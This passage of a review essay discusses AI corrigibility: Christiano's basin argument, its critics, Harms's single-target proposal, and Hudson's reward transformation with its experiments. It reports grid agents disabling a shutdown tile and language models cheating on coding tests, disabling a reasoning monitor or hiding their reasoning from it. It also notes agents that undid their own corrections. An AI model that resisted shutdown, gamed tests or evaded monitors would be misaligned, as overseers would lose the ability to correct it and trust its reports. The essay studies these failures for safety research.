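Shah's reply answers the counting argument well, but it doesn't establish that the single mechanism exists. Another participant in the discussion distinguished the claim that a fully corrigible system stays corrigible from the claim that a partly corrigible system fills in what is missing. The participant found the second claim less plausible because a system judges possible improvements by its current definition of "what people want". If that definition has a gap, the system may not recognize that anything needs repair.

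### When the overseer is wrong

Even a system that stays corrigible moves only towards what its overseers ask for. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that a person and her corrigible AI can be seen as one agent, which may have a distorted version of the person's true values, assuming people can be wrong about their own values. The person may give too much weight to a current ideology or avoid arguments against her beliefs. Many powerful people prefer advisers who agree with them, and a corrigible AI could become another such adviser.

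Christiano's conclusion therefore seems to depend on a second basin, in which people's own values improve over time. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly might benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose part of its advantage.

One reply to Dai was that corrigibility still avoids locking in a machine's best guess about what people value. Dai answered that corrigibility could be the riskier approach. If an AI had learned an explicit account of people's values, including their dislike of criticism, developers could examine that account and might see that it was unsafe.

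Another commenter doubted that there would be only one end point. People shape the AI through their corrections, and the AI shapes the society the next generation grows up in. Each step could look reasonable to people at the time and still lead somewhere that people today would rightly reject. This is a slower version of the problem of systems that influence their own feedback, and it could arise even if the AI never tried to manipulate anyone.

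### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms (2024), in *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), proposed avoiding conflicts between corrigibility and other goals by making corrigibility an AI's only goal. Developers usually aim for a mixture, such as being helpful, harmless and open to correction, but almost any other goal gives a system some reason to avoid being changed. Harms's AI would aim only to empower the people in charge of it, without manipulating them, and would do a task such as writing a memo because they asked. He expected an almost corrigible AI to help its creators make it fully corrigible.

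Harms also tried to define empowerment mathematically, and in 2025 he reported that his formula had a disastrous flaw. It imagines that a person really holds one wish, draws a second wish at random, and compares two requests by how well the results satisfy the second wish:

power = average score when she asks for the second wish − average score when she asks for her own.

The power score was meant to reward an AI whose behaviour depends on what people ask for. Suppose a user is equally likely to want an upbeat memo or a sober one. A result scores 1 if it satisfies the wish it is judged against and 0 if it doesn't. A helpful AI always delivers what she asks for, so the first average, where she asks for the wish being judged, is 1. The second average, where she asks for a wish chosen independently, is 0.5, because the two wishes match half the time. The AI's power score is 0.5.

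Another AI might obey her when her request differs from her real wish but wreck everything, scoring −10, when they match. The first average is then halfway between 1 and −10, or −4.5. The second is −10, because there her request always matches her wish. The power score is −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5, far higher than the helpful AI's. Real people mostly ask for what they want, so this AI would wreck everything nearly every time.

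Removing the second term would get rid of this incentive, but Harms worried that the AI might then gather resources whenever a request was unclear. He discarded the formula. He wrote that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the flaw.

He had a second, more general doubt, which came from conversations with Gillen. In the basin picture, systems are near each other if they are about equally corrigible. But developers change weights and designs, and two systems with similar corrigibility may differ greatly in both. For example, if no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, the last small step to perfect corrigibility would require an entirely different kind of system. Such large changes could also take a system out of the basin.

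Harms still thinks corrigibility is a better target than human values, because it is simpler and a near miss might be recoverable. He no longer expects developers to achieve it by testing and fixing alone.

### Tests on a lake, storms at sea

Gillen compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, when the builders can test it only on a lake. The builders find and fix leaks and poor handling, but after that they can learn nothing more from the tests. They need a theory of waves, salt and rust to know how much stronger the hull must be.

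Gillen thinks an AI's corrigibility could fail after it has run large research projects, learned from them, helped to redesign itself and thought hard about why it acts as it does, even if earlier tests showed no sign of a problem. Similarly, a person's habits can please her teachers for years until she examines them and decides that she doesn't endorse them. Training against examples of bad behaviour, the usual remedy in machine learning, makes this kind of failure harder to detect because it may remove the behaviour and leave its cause in place.

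The tests could become misleading as repairs continue. Suppose a system has ten flaws, eight of which the tests can detect, and each round of repair removes half of the detectable flaws that remain. After five rounds, the number of detectable flaws has fallen by 97%, but an average of 2.25 flaws remain, including the two that the tests can't detect.

A corrigible AI could help look for hidden flaws, but Gillen argues that it would mostly be speculating about its own future, as the researchers are. Gillen considers this route to advanced AI "near guaranteed to fail", but bases that estimate on imagining many flaws that could pass every test, and admits that the exercise can exaggerate the danger. *Similar Models Learn Differently* gives some experimental support to a milder version of the claim, because its two copies of a model passed the same tests and then diverged under identical further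 training.

One person who replied to the post largely agreed, and expected an AI to be on people's side until it discovered that its goals differed from theirs. Another asked why the AI couldn't notice a problem as it emerged and report it before it took hold. Gillen accepted that this could happen but thought most such changes would be quick, since a person who sees that a habit is harmful usually stops endorsing it at once. The second commenter replied that people often take a long time to drop such habits, and that they tend to lose a religious faith in stages. Gillen agreed this was a decent analogy. It is therefore unclear how much warning developers would get, which matters because a slow change would leave time for correction.

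A third commenter defended the basin on different grounds, arguing that an AI that knows it doesn't fully understand what people want will keep learning, and can do more of the correcting itself as it becomes more capable. Even a very confident AI, the commenter said, should look for new explanations if people react in a way it had considered a one-in-a-billion event. Gillen objected that such a system stops deferring to people once it has learned enough. The commenter accepted this, and was content for the AI to eventually treat people's corrections as one source of data among others. The commenter was therefore still defending the claim that the system becomes accurate, but had given up the claim that people can always correct it.

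### Building acceptance into the reward

In *Corrigibility Transformation* (ICML 2026), Hudson tries to construct a corrigible goal directly, without relying on a system to become corrigible. The method takes almost any goal and changes how the agent receives reward for it.

In the main example, an agent has to cross a grid to reach a target. One tile on the way usually sends a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere disables that tile. If the agent can refuse, it goes straight to the target and ignores the request. If the designers forbid refusal, it has a reason to press the button first. If they reward it for shutting down, it has a reason to wait on the tile until a request comes.

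Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse any request at no cost, so it gains nothing by pressing the button. The agent then receives, for each action, the total reward it could expect under the original goal if it refused all requests. It gets this amount whether it refuses or not, plus a small bonus δ if it accepts:

new reward = expected original reward if it refuses + δ (only if it accepts).

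The table uses invented values. Reaching the target is worth 10, taking the detour is worth −1, the tile sends a shutdown request nine times in ten, and δ is 0.5.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept | 1 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 9.5 |

Under the new goal, the agent does best by going straight to the target and accepting a shutdown if one is requested. It gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, even if no request comes, so it has no reason to provoke one. The agent also has to be *myopic*, meaning it cares only about the reward for its current action. It receives that reward after choosing the action but before carrying it out, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

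Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself. As long as nobody requests an update, the agent does as well as it would have with the original goal. An extension covers agents that create other agents, but it assumes that the designers already know which actions would create an incorrigible agent.

Other conditions are harder to meet outside a gridworld. Refusing an update must reduce the agent's reward less than any other way of preventing it. The agent must also have learned the transformed goal and must predict reward honestly. Hudson's earlier, informal account, *defining corrigible and useful goals*, adds that the agent should consider only what its actions cause. A commenter on that account objected that estimating the rewards for refusal could require a long period of training in which the agent does refuse, which seems safe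 only in a simulation. Hudson suggested starting from a model that already understands the world well.

The method also removes only the agent's reasons to avoid correction itself. An agent with the transformed goal will still take apart an off switch if the parts are useful for its task, as in the case that troubled Carey. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may block a shutdown as a side effect of something else.

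### What the tests showed

In the first grid experiment, Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. With the transformation, 89% to 92% of agents accepted a shutdown from the approved tile. This was close to the maximum, because the tile sent a request only 90% of the time. With the other four methods, fewer than 10% of agents accepted. Agents that couldn't refuse pressed the button in 62% to 80% of runs, as the theory predicts. In a second experiment, where agents picked fruit, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation when fruit was plentiful but less well when it was scarce.

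Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by changing only the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. The prompt told them to cheat, and said that a monitor would read their reasoning and block the code if it detected the plan. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Goal in the prompt | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Hid their reasoning |
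|---|---|---|---|
| Pass without getting caught, can't disable the monitor | 91.7 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
| Pass without getting caught, can disable the monitor | 87.0 | 73.4 | 17.3 |
| Transformed goal, can disable the monitor | 92.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Under the transformed goal, the models were instructed to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% may therefore show only that they followed that instruction. The change in the last column is more interesting, because a model that was only forbidden to disable the monitor might have hidden its reasoning instead. But Hudson didn't test a plain prohibition, and most of the hiding came from one model, Kimi-K2.5.

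### Accepting correction and becoming accurate

The models with the transformed goal stopped avoiding the monitor but went on cheating in 92.2% of cases. The prompt had asked for cheating and the transformation leaves the original goal alone, so this isn't a failure of the method. It does show that a system can have one property in Christiano's argument, accepting correction, without the other, becoming accurate as a result. The chemistry models in the last section accepted correction readily but became less accurate.

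The recursion from the first section can show how the two properties combine to form a basin. Let the error *e* run from 0 to 1 and grow by 10% per round if nobody intervenes. Suppose the overseers can find and correctly describe a share *d* of it each round, and the system accepts a share 1 − *e* of their corrections, so that a system with larger errors resists more. The share of the error that feedback removes is then

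k = d · (1 − e).

The error shrinks only if *k* is above about 0.09. If *d* is 0.2, a system improves if its starting error is below about 0.55 and gets worse if it is above that. If *d* is 0.1, the boundary falls to a starting error of about 0.09. If *d* is 0.05, there is no basin, and even a system that accepts every correction gets steadily worse. These numbers are invented, but they show that the width of the basin depends on the overseers as much as on the system. Christiano's agent would raise *d* by pointing out its own mistakes. Hudson's transformation only removes the agent's resistance to correction and gives it no reason to point out its mistakes.

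Researchers could look for a basin by planting errors of different sizes in copies of one model, including errors in how willingly it accepts correction. Each copy would help people choose its next round of training, and a comparison group would go through the same rounds without the model's help. If Christiano is right, copies that start close enough to the target should converge on it, and the model's help should let them converge from farther away. Researchers would have to measure convergence with tests they had not used to choose the training, or hidden flaws would go unnoticed. They would also have to measure each copy several times, because noise alone could produce an apparent restoring force like the one Dongre and colleagues found.

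Hudson's experiments test whether an agent accepts a single update, not whether repeated corrections make it more corrigible. Little other work seems to be under way. Harms told Robert Wiblin in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time. The nearest evidence from ordinary agents is mildly discouraging. In the SecondChance tests, some agents undid their own corrections, though there is no sign that they did so to protect a goal.
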